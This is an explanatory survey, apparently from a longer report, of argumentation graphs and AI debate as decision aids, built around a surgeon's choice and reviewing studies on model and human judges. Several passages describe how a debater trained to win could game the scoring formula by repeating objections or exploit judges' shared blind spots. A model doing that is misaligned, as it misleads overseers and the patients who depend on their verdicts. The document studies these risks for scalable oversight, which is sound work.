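*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) used this method with three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that advised a team about a client. One agent prioritized the relationship with the client, another risk, and the third finance. Each kept its own notes on eight events, including a 15 percent discount for the client. When a question came in, each agent proposed an answer, read the other proposals, and could attack any that it thought would mislead the person asking. There was one round of attacks and no judge.

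For a question about the company's risk exposure, the risk agent attacked both other proposals, and the finance agent attacked the relationship agent's. Nothing attacked the risk agent's proposal, so it entered the extension first. Neither of the others had a defender, so the risk agent's answer became the response. For a question about how to prepare for a quarterly review, every agent attacked both of the others. The extension was empty, and the system reported three conflicting recommendations instead of choosing one.

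A surgeon might well prefer "undecided" to a forced recommendation. But the result depends on the agents raising the right attacks. When the question was whether the discount had been a good decision, no agent attacked another and all three answers were accepted, though elsewhere in the paper Sadowski and Chudziak expect a very similar question to produce incompatible answers. The calculation gives the same result whether the agents agree or have missed an objection. Sadowski and Chudziak present the four questions they tried as a demonstration and make no claim about accuracy. They acknowledge that with only three agents, simpler rules would often give the same result.

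A more basic problem with Dung's framework for medical decisions is that every attack counts fully. Suppose the debater arguing for waiting attacks A by adding, "He took a blood thinner this morning", and nobody replies. A is now out, even though the team could prepare for the bleeding. An unanswered minor objection defeats a strong argument, which would reward whichever side objected last.

### Adding weights and supports

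A weighted framework (formally, a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework) allows arguments to support as well as attack each other. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its weight before counting its attackers and supporters. A rule then turns the base scores into final strengths. Most of the systems below use a rule from 2016 known as DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the main claim. For each argument with base score τ:

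1. Combine the final strengths of its attackers, x₁ to xₖ, into one attacking force: v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ). If there are no attackers, v⁻ is 0.
2. Combine its supporters in the same way into a supporting force, v⁺.
3. Compare the two forces:
   - If they are equal, the final strength is τ.
   - If v⁻ is larger, the final strength is τ × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)).
   - If v⁺ is larger, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ) × (v⁺ − v⁻).

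For example, if the attackers outweigh the supporters by 0.2, the argument loses a fifth of its base score. If the supporters outweigh the attackers by 0.2, its score rises a fifth of the way from the base score to 1.

In the hospital example, suppose the claim "operate now" starts at a neutral 0.5. The high lactate (base score 0.7) supports it, and "dehydration explains the lactate" (0.6) attacks it. The failure of fluids to lower the lactate (0.8) attacks the dehydration argument.

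The argument about fluids has no attackers, so it keeps its strength of 0.8. It reduces the dehydration argument's strength to 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12. The claim then has a supporting force of 0.7 and an attacking force of 0.12, so its strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.12) = 0.79. If a strength of 0.5 or more counts as a recommendation to operate, the verdict is surgery.

Now suppose the pharmacy reports that it can't supply a drug to reverse the blood thinner until morning. The surgeon adds this as a second attack on the claim, with a base score of 0.9. The attacking force becomes 1 − (1 − 0.12)(1 − 0.9) = 0.912, which exceeds the support by 0.212. The claim's score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.212) = 0.394, and the verdict changes to waiting. If another hospital then offers to send the drug within the hour, the surgeon might lower the second attack's base score to 0.3, and the claim's score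 would rise to about 0.66.

The surgeon can follow each of these changes with a calculator. But a strength of 0.79 does not mean a 79 percent chance that surgery is the better choice, because the rule does not connect the number to how often such patients do well.

### Having a language model build the graph

Until recently, specialists had to build these graphs by hand. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave the job to a language model. Their method decides whether a claim is true in four steps:

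1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of those arguments.
2. The model gives each argument a base score.
3. DF-QuAD computes the final strength of the claim.
4. The claim counts as true if its strength is at least 0.5.

This method separates arguing from deciding, as debate does, but it is not a debate between agents, because one model writes both sides and no agent is trying to win. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) argues that this separation lets a user contest a decision as well as read an explanation of it. In the paper's example, a system recommends a drug, the doctor adds a contraindication as an attack, and the recommendation may change. How well people can find and correct errors this way is a separate question.

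*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several models. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini each wrote arguments about a claim without seeing the others' work. A program merged the arguments into one graph, and GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, scored each argument. The models therefore cooperated as a team. The tests had 500 claims each and covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning questions and medical exam questions.

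When the claim's starting score was 0.5, the merged graph was right on 71.5, 69.5 and 58.0 percent of these tests respectively. A plain vote among the three small models was right on 72.4, 64.2 and 57.0 percent. Ng and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini score the claim as well as the arguments, and used the claim's score as its starting point. This raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, far more than any other choice they tested. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking a stronger model whether the claim was true.

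### Graphs against direct answers

The table compares graphs with direct answers in three studies. The "neutral start" graphs begin with the claim at 0.5 and have no special training. The last column shows the best of several versions, which slightly favours the graphs. All figures are percentages, and those for real-world claims average the accuracy on true, false and uncertain claims.

| Test | Model answering directly | Direct answer | Graph, neutral start | Best graph |
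|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o-mini | 80.2 | 71.5 | 83.7 |
| Multi-step questions | GPT-4o-mini | 79.4 | 69.5 | 80.4 |
| Medical exam claims | GPT-4o-mini | 76.0 | 58.0 | 73.3 |
| True, false or uncertain claims | Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| Real-world claims | Qwen3-8B | 45.4 | 40.6 | 47.1 |
| Outcomes of human debates | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4 | 65.7 | 78.4 |

The neutral graph did worse than a direct answer on all six tests. The best version did better on five, usually by a few points, but worse on the medical claims. Ng and colleagues suspect that the small models lacked the medical knowledge to write good arguments. If so, a graph with poor arguments can make a well-informed model less accurate.

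The last row comes from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), which is the most recent of these comparisons and used the strongest model. The task was to predict the outcomes of 2,186 cases based on human arguments, such as whether a reply changed someone's mind, which side won a debate, or whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. A prediction therefore counted as correct if it matched what people had decided, which may differ from what was right.

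The method in Argumentative LLMs scored 65.7 percent, almost nine points below a direct answer and more than ten below a vote among five answers (76.4 percent). Han and colleagues improved the method by basing each argument on what one of the speakers had said, and by scoring an argument's validity separately from its bearing on the claim. With a neutral start, their graph scored 74.8 percent, about the same as a direct answer. It reached 78.4 percent only when it started from the estimate of a second model, Perplexity Decider, a gain of 1.4 points over the 77.0 percent that model scored on its own.

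The formula was more accurate than a model judge, reaching the right verdict 78.4 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 73.9 percent of the time when it read the same arguments and decided for itself, and 75.1 percent when it was also given the links, scores and starting estimate. The graph helped most when the starting estimate was near 50 percent. When that estimate gave either answer a probability of at least 80 percent, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. This fits the earlier finding that debating clear cases can undo correct answers.

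Han and colleagues also tested graphs for checking facts against web pages. An earlier system, ArgRAG, builds a weighted graph from the passages that a search returns. With ten passages per question, ArgRAG scored 68.7, 62.3 and 79.5 percent on three tests, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering directly from the same passages, scored 78.2, 78.0 and 83.0 percent.

Their alternative uses Dung's unweighted framework. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, and the model receives a list of the passages the framework accepts. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but its article attributed the hole to a tear from vomiting. The article had the higher credibility score, so it attacked the headline, and the model, which had got the question wrong without the graph, correctly answered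 no.

Such conflicts were uncommon. With ten passages, the graph rejected none of them in 73 to 94 percent of cases, so it gave the model no useful information. Using the graph only when it rejected at least one passage raised test scores by 0.2 to 2.5 points. On one test, giving the model the list without the credibility scores lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 76.7 percent.

### A graph against a judged debate

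Ng and colleagues also compared their graph with an adversarial debate. Two of the small models argued for three rounds, one assigned to defend the correct answer and the other the wrong one, and GPT-4o-mini judged. On the test of common misconceptions, the best debate between Llama and Phi reached the right verdict 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for the graph the same two models built. On the other two tests, the deeper graph beat every debate.

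The best debate results depended on which model defended the correct answer. When Llama defended it and Phi attacked it, the judge was right 84.2 percent of the time. When they swapped sides, with Phi still speaking first, the figure fell to 59.4 percent. A hospital can't assign the correct side to the stronger debater, because it doesn't know which side is correct. Across all four arrangements of Llama and Phi, the judge averaged about 74 percent, below the 80.2 percent it scored alone.

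These results favour the graph, though the debate was a poor test of the original idea. Irving and colleagues meant debate to help a judge who knows less than the debaters, but here the judge was the strongest model. The graph also had an advantage because it started from GPT-4o-mini's own opinion of each claim. However, GPT-4o-mini read about 4,000 tokens per claim to score a shallow graph and 12,000 to 13,000 to score a deeper one, compared with about 500 to judge a debate. Scoring several arguments in one prompt would reduce the number of tokens needed for the graph, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

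### Training the scores

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained the model that assigns base scores, using Qwen3-8B. They also allowed a third verdict, "uncertain". A claim is false if its final strength is at most one third, true if it is at least two thirds, and uncertain otherwise. With these thresholds, the hospital's revised figure of 0.394 would count as uncertain rather than as advice to wait.

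No correct base scores are available to train on. But the DF-QuAD formula can be used to calculate how a small change in any argument's score would alter the verdict, so the verdict's error can be passed back through the formula to adjust each score. A GAN's generator learns through its discriminator in a similar way. Training therefore required only claims with known labels, and the developers used 1,000.

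Trained scores raised accuracy from 58.5 to 67.7 percent on the first test and, in a different version, from 40.6 to 47.1 percent on real-world claims. The best models trained on the same data to answer directly scored 65.9 and 48.5 percent. The graph was therefore slightly ahead on the first test and slightly behind on the second, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Also training the model to write better arguments made little difference. With a second model, Gemma-4-E4B, even the best trained graph was less accurate on both tests than answering directly without training.

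Training for the right verdict also made some of the individual scores less sensible. Freedman and colleagues checked whether the scores followed the expected order for sets of four arguments running from strong to weak. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 before training and 0.71 in the version that scored 67.7 percent. Further training on ranked and reworded arguments raised agreement to 0.92, but accuracy on the first test fell to 58.4 percent. A surgeon who inspects the graph needs both an accurate verdict and sensible scores, because the graph explains a correct verdict poorly if the weak arguments have the high scores.

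### Corrections that carry over to other patients

In the systems above, a correction to a graph affects only one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, which reuses the same graphs for every patient. ArgEval reads clinical guidelines once and builds a general graph for each treatment, in which each argument has a condition, such as a patient age range. For a new patient, a language model extracts the relevant facts, and a program deletes the arguments whose conditions don't apply. DF-QuAD then scores each treatment.

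ArgEval was tested on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients. An oncologist helped write and review the rules for which treatments suited which patients, and these rules gave a correct label for each of the 3,240 patient-treatment pairs. The test compared each model's direct answers with eight versions of ArgEval, which differed only in settings such as the depth of the graph. With gpt-oss-20b, direct answers matched the labels 87.8 percent of the time, and the ArgEval versions 44.3 to 84.9 percent. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers scored 86.3 percent and ArgEval 62.8 to 88.2 percent. Giving each treatment its own starting score usually lowered accuracy, probably because a treatment can be good in general but wrong for a particular patient.

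Dejl and colleagues tested corrections on a version that matched 80.1 percent of the labels. For one elderly patient, the graph had favoured a long course of radiotherapy because the arguments for it outweighed those for giving older people a shorter course, so they adjusted the base scores of these arguments. They also reworded two definitions so that the model would recognise a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as a reason against surgery. After these changes, the match across all 360 patients rose to 87.8 percent, about the same as for direct answers.

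The result shows that one correction can improve many later decisions, but real patients would probably benefit less. The invented patients differed in only four medically relevant features, so many of them resembled the patient whose case Dejl and colleagues corrected. Dejl and colleagues also knew the right answers when they made the changes. The measure was lenient too, because its score ranges overlapped. A score from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", from 0.25 to 0.75 "maybe recommended", and from 0 to 0.5 "not recommended". A score of exactly 0.5 would therefore seem to match every label, and a graph with a neutral start gives exactly 0.5 when none of its arguments apply. However, ArgEval's ranking of the treatments also improved, and the ranking measure does not have this problem.

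A wrong base score in a shared graph affects every patient who meets the argument's condition, so a hospital would need to test any correction on past cases before adopting it.

### One debate, different verdicts

DF-QuAD is only one of several reasonable rules. Another, quadratic energy, adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. If the result is z, the argument moves a fraction z²/(1 + z²) of the way from its base score towards 1 if z is positive, or towards 0 if z is negative. Applied to the hospital's graph, the two rules give these strengths for "operate now":

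| Graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Original four arguments | 0.790, operate | 0.550, operate |
| With a second attack of 0.9 | 0.394, wait | 0.379, wait |
| With a second attack of 0.6 instead | 0.526, operate | 0.467, wait |

The rules differ mainly in how much a rebuttal weakens the argument it attacks. The argument about fluids reduces the strength of the dehydration argument from 0.6 to 0.12 under DF-QuAD, but only to 0.37 under quadratic energy. As a result, the two rules give opposite verdicts for any second attack with a strength between about 0.34 and 0.65. Nothing in the patient's file shows which rule is right. When Freedman and colleagues retrained their scoring models with quadratic energy, some versions improved and others got worse, by up to ten points, and neither rule was better overall.

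Small changes in base scores can have the same effect. In the last row of the table, lowering the support from 0.7 to 0.6 would change the DF-QuAD verdict to waiting. Language models' scores vary by about this much when the same argument is reworded. In Freedman and colleagues' 2026 tests, the variance across rewordings averaged 0.013 before training, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11. In one example from Han and colleagues, two rebuttals raised a claim from 0.49 to 0.53, which corrected a wrong prediction.

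A debater could also exploit the formula by repeating itself. DF-QuAD counts each attack as a separate reason, so adding one attack of 0.5 to the original graph leaves "operate now" at 0.57, but adding the same attack twice in different words lowers it to 0.46 and reverses the verdict. Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments with similar meanings, and accuracy fell by about 0.8 points on average. But their models had no reason to repeat themselves, whereas debaters trained to win might learn to.

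In CHAL, the debate system from *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, agents with different philosophical outlooks attack one another's positions, and a separate adjudicator rules on each exchange. The agents and the adjudicator all run on o4-mini. Each position is a graph in which evidence and assumptions support claims, and the claims support a thesis. No claim can be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. By default, the strength of a thesis with n claims is their average strength multiplied by n/(n + 1), a formula designed to reward having more claims. Three claims of strength 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.60. Adding a fourth claim of strength 0.7 lowers the average to 0.775 but raises the thesis strength to 0.775 × 4/5 = 0.62.

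The adjudicator's values mattered more than this formula. The adjudicator scores each challenge and reply for logic and for ethics, and the user chooses how much each counts. In ten debates per setting on whether free will exists, the empiricist agent did better when only logic counted and when logic and ethics were balanced. When only ethics counted, the agent that believed in the supernatural did better with similar arguments. The experiment did not measure accuracy, because the question has no agreed answer. In the hospital too, a judge's priorities can determine a verdict that seems to come from a formula.

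### What the surgeon could use a graph for

A hospital could use a graph to test how firm a debate's conclusion is and leave the decision to the surgeon. An agent that took no part in the debate would turn the transcript into a graph and link each argument to the passage it came from, as Vasileiou and colleagues recommend. The surgeon would check that the graph includes the objections she considers important and that no argument appears twice. A program would then compute the verdict under both rules, keeping the claim at a neutral 0.5, and repeat the calculation with each argument's base score raised and lowered by 0.1.

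The original hospital graph passes this check, since every version favours operating. When the bleeding risk is added as a second attack of 0.6, the rules disagree. The DF-QuAD verdict also reverses if the support from the high lactate is 0.1 lower or the attack from the bleeding risk is 0.1 higher. The program should then report that the arguments are inconclusive and identify the bleeding risk as the point to resolve. To resolve it, the surgeon can call the pharmacy about the reversal drug.

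## Choosing the judge

In the hospital example, the surgeon has judged every debate herself, but the hospital could instead give the transcript to another model or combine verdicts from several people or models. A person can examine the patient and take responsibility for the decision, but has little time and may know less than the debaters. A model can judge thousands of debates cheaply, but it may have the same blind spots as the debaters. In recent experiments, debate made people more accurate on unfamiliar questions, while its effect on model judges ranged from a modest improvement to a large drop in accuracy. Most of the evidence fits the rule that debate helps when it supplies something the judge lacks and can check.

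### Judges with and without the evidence

The first clearly positive results came from experiments in which judges could not see the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped both people and weaker models find the right answer, and more persuasive debaters helped more. Accuracy also varied less from person to person than in consultancy, which would matter to a hospital where many surgeons take turns on night duty. When people reached the wrong verdict in a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

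Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and it sometimes lowered accuracy, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. The researchers read 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

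Human judges can also be impatient. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues studied debates between skilled people and found that many wrong verdicts came from judges who ended the debate too early. Some stopped after one round, and others as soon as they changed their minds. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. The surgeon could adopt this rule with only another minute of reading.

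### 507 people and eight models

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets and quantum computers. One pair concerned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Each of the 507 participants saw only one debate or consultancy, in one of five versions of the experiment. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

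Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Of the 80 who heard a single consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 points for debate.

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but people were still right only 57.6 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Accuracy among those who began with a false general belief rose from 20.0 to only 44.4 percent. With groups of this size, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

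Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to eight models. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after the models read a debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
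| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Only GPT-5.2 was clearly more accurate after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by about six points after a debate, which could be chance (p = 0.068), and by about eight after consultancy, which was statistically significant. All three small models did worse after a debate, and Gemma did slightly worse than random guessing.

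The "before" column shows that all eight models were more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate, probably because the models' training data included the facts. For a question of general knowledge, a hospital would do better to ask a strong model than to have a person judge a debate. Questions about a patient's file are different because no model has seen the file before.

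To test judges that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, much as Rahman and colleagues did in their 2025 work on strong prior beliefs. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 percent correct before the debate to 8.1 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A change may therefore reflect how the model weighed these two instructions more than how it weighed the arguments.

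The experiment has other limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. At least one general claim they counted as true is open to dispute, namely that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Each question also depends on a single fact, whereas the surgeon has to weigh several findings against each other.

### When a critic helps a model judge

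Elasky and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a critic can help a weaker model decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The judge saw the problem and the proposer's solution. The proposer then defended the solution, either alone or with a critic that could agree or object. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from examples of coloured grids.

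The judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. If three quarters of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 75 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 43 out of 100.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached the correct verdict.

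| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
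| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. Approving a wrong answer is the kind of error a hospital most wants to avoid, since a wrong recommendation that passes review may reach a patient.

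The successful pairings differed from the others in two ways. Their critics were better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the critic for Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better. The successful judges also treated the critic's statement as a claim to check, while the other two tended to summarise it as testimony and did less of their own work once a critic had spoken. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the experiments, describes the hope that a judge can test a whole answer by testing one local claim within it, which a judge can't do if it only reports who said what.

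The two conditions are only a plausible explanation, since the experiment tested just five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The checking rates come from samples of 51 to 89 verdicts and could be off by 10 points or more, but the drop from 82 to 31 percent is too large to be noise.

In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic. If the judge is about as good as the critic, the hospital could use the critic's verdict directly. The main reason to keep a judge is that the critic can't be fully trusted. A critic that is usually right can still be wrong about a particular patient, or may have learned to win arguments, and a surgeon who checks its claims has a chance to notice.

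Improving the judge can provide much of the same benefit as debate. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the debate score stayed at about 83.5. Simplifying the judge's instructions also raised the consultancy score, which reduced debate's original 14-point advantage to 7.3 points. With both changes, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger judge's score and lowered the smaller judge's score.

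Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening stance. But in training, Kenton and colleagues found that letting the proposer reply almost made up for weakening the judge. A hospital using a strong model as the judge could therefore probably save money by stopping after the first critique. Neither experiment tested people as judges, and they may need a reply to understand why an objection fails.

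### Why the two studies can both be right

Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but mostly not model judges. Elasky and colleagues, who used no human judges, found that it helped some models a great deal. In the Carro study, the judge had to know or learn a fact, and one debater always had to defend a false statement. In the Elasky study, the judge could in principle work out the answer from the problem, and both debaters chose their own positions.

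Much of the pattern makes sense if debate has to give the judge something the judge lacks. Most of the facts about mirror molecules and nuclear fusion were new to people, so the debaters could inform them. The larger models had already learned most of these facts, so debate could add little, but it could still mislead them. On the programming tasks and puzzles, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors.

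This doesn't explain why the three small models lost accuracy when judging a far more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The likely reason is that they couldn't check what they read, which the effect of speaking order described below supports. But nobody measured how often Claude Opus 4.5 itself could identify the right statement, so the gap between debater and judge can't be calculated. Elasky and colleagues also warn that their conditions may not carry over neatly to debates with assigned positions.

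The debaters may have found an entry in the file that the surgeon hasn't read, so they could tell her something new, as they could Carro's participants. She can also open the file and check it, as the better model judges checked the code. Unlike Carro's participants, she is an expert, so she may gain less from the arguments but judge them better.

### Order, length and pressure

A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 83.3 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4 percent when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in Carro and colleagues' comparison, which used instructed beliefs. The bias can also favour the second speaker, as it did in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which debaters spoke in turn and could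 answer each other within a round.

If the judge is a model, the hospital needs to compare its verdicts with the arguments shown in each order, even if the debaters write simultaneously. A human judge would remember the first reading, so the hospital can instead have two surgeons each read the debate in a different order.

Elasky and colleagues mention that earlier research has found two further biases in model judges, a preference for longer answers and a preference for text the judge might have written. A strict word limit removes most of the first bias. To reduce the second, the hospital can use a judge from a different developer than either debater. If it has only two suitable models, it could run the debate with each as judge and see whether the winner changes.

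Some model judges also change their verdicts under mild pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a test that repeats the question, challenges the verdict, and then keeps pushing back; the judges often reversed themselves when challenged. A judge can do this even if it scores well on questions with known answers, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose one. Before relying on a model judge, the hospital could challenge a sample of its verdicts without offering new evidence and count how many change.

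### Panels and shared errors

A panel of judges can be more reliable than one person for the same reason a vote among agents can, as long as each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) starts from this result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If the judges' accuracy is known, the best vote gives each judge a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. A judge with 80 percent accuracy gets a weight of 1.39, and one with 60 percent gets 0.41, so the better judge should outvote three of the weaker ones. A judge who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the panel should count that judge's vote for the other side.

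Nobody knows these probabilities for a new case, so Carro and colleagues used each judge's stated confidence instead. They grouped individual human verdicts on the same debate into panels of three, 72 in all. A simple majority was right in 31 panels before the debate and 45 (62.5 percent) after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised those figures to 33 and 47 (65.3 percent). Both improvements from before to after the debate were significant, but weighting beat a simple majority by only two panels. Confidence plausibly helps, because in a larger pool of human judges, those who reported a confidence of 75 or more were right 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for everyone.

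Discussion didn't improve on these votes. In another group, people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 percent while their confidence rose by five points. If the hospital asks several surgeons, it should collect their verdicts before they talk.

Panels of models did less well. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some given true beliefs in their instructions and others false ones. Neither voting method produced a significant gain from debate, and seven judges were no better than three. Confidence was a poor basis for weighting votes, because it followed the belief in a model's instructions more closely than it followed the truth. Requiring three copies to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

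Discussion between judges worked better in mixed panels. Among three copies of one model, an outnumbered judge that was right switched to a wrong answer 25.8 percent of the time, while one that was wrong switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. When the three judges could be different models, these figures were 18.7 and 25.8 percent, so outnumbered judges were more likely to switch if they were wrong. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

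That gain looks smaller given that the same judges had been right 61.3 percent of the time before they read the debate. The mixed judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. The researchers did not test a vote among mixed judges, the arrangement the theory most clearly supports.

Adding judges may achieve so little because they make mostly the same mistakes, as the top judges did in *SLMJury* (2026). In that study, small models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge, Phi-4. Disagreement can also limit a panel's usefulness. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of models judged 60 debates and was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of its decisions, so the researchers based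 their main conclusions on other evidence.

Mistakes that judges share become more dangerous when a debater is trying to win. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Suppose every judge is right 80 percent of the time on ordinary cases but only 30 percent of the time on arguments that exploit a weakness they share. On those arguments, a majority of three judges is right 21.6 percent of the time and a majority of seven only 12.6 percent, so adding judges makes the result worse. If only one of the three has the weakness and the other two are still right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 73.6 percent of the time.

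An average accuracy score would hide this weakness if the test contained few such arguments, but a debater trained against one judge could learn to produce them often. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, notes that both the institute's outline of a safety argument for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. The post considers changes to the debate, including when to consult people and how to train the judges.

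The hospital can take simpler precautions. It can choose judges with different training and habits, such as a surgeon, a radiologist and a model from another developer, and have them vote separately. If it trains its debaters, it should keep one judge out of the training and compare that judge's verdicts with those of the judge that sets the reward. If the two increasingly disagree, that would suggest the debaters are learning to exploit the training judge. At night, when only one surgeon is available, a second opinion from a model is more realistic than a full panel, and the surgeon would have reason to phone a colleague if the model disagreed.

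### Testing the judge before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing two things before using debate: whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The hospital could test both on past cases in which surgeons saw whether the bowel had lost its blood supply.

1. **Measure the judge alone.** A surgeon reads each file with a proposed answer about the blood supply and marks the answer right or wrong. Some of the proposed answers should be wrong.
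2. **Measure the critic alone.** The critic marks the same answers, without an opponent or a judge.
3. **Measure them together.** Another surgeon of similar experience marks the answers after reading the critic's statement, so that nobody judges the same patient twice.
4. **Test for checking.** In some statements, the hospital inserts a false claim, such as a quotation from a blood test that a later one replaced. It counts how often the surgeon opens the file and finds the problem.

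The test needs more cases than a hospital might expect. If the surgeon and the critic disagree on 30 of 100 patients, and the critic is right about 20 of those, the critic is more accurate by ten percentage points. But two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. With 200 patients and the same proportions, this would happen less than one time in fifty.

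The past cases also need clear answers. In earlier debates that Elasky and Nakasako ran on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to faults in the tasks and the tests used to grade them, and an automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In the hospital, an answer such as "surgery was the right choice" would cause similar trouble, because two good surgeons could disagree about it even afterward. An answer such as "the bowel had lost its blood supply" is safer.

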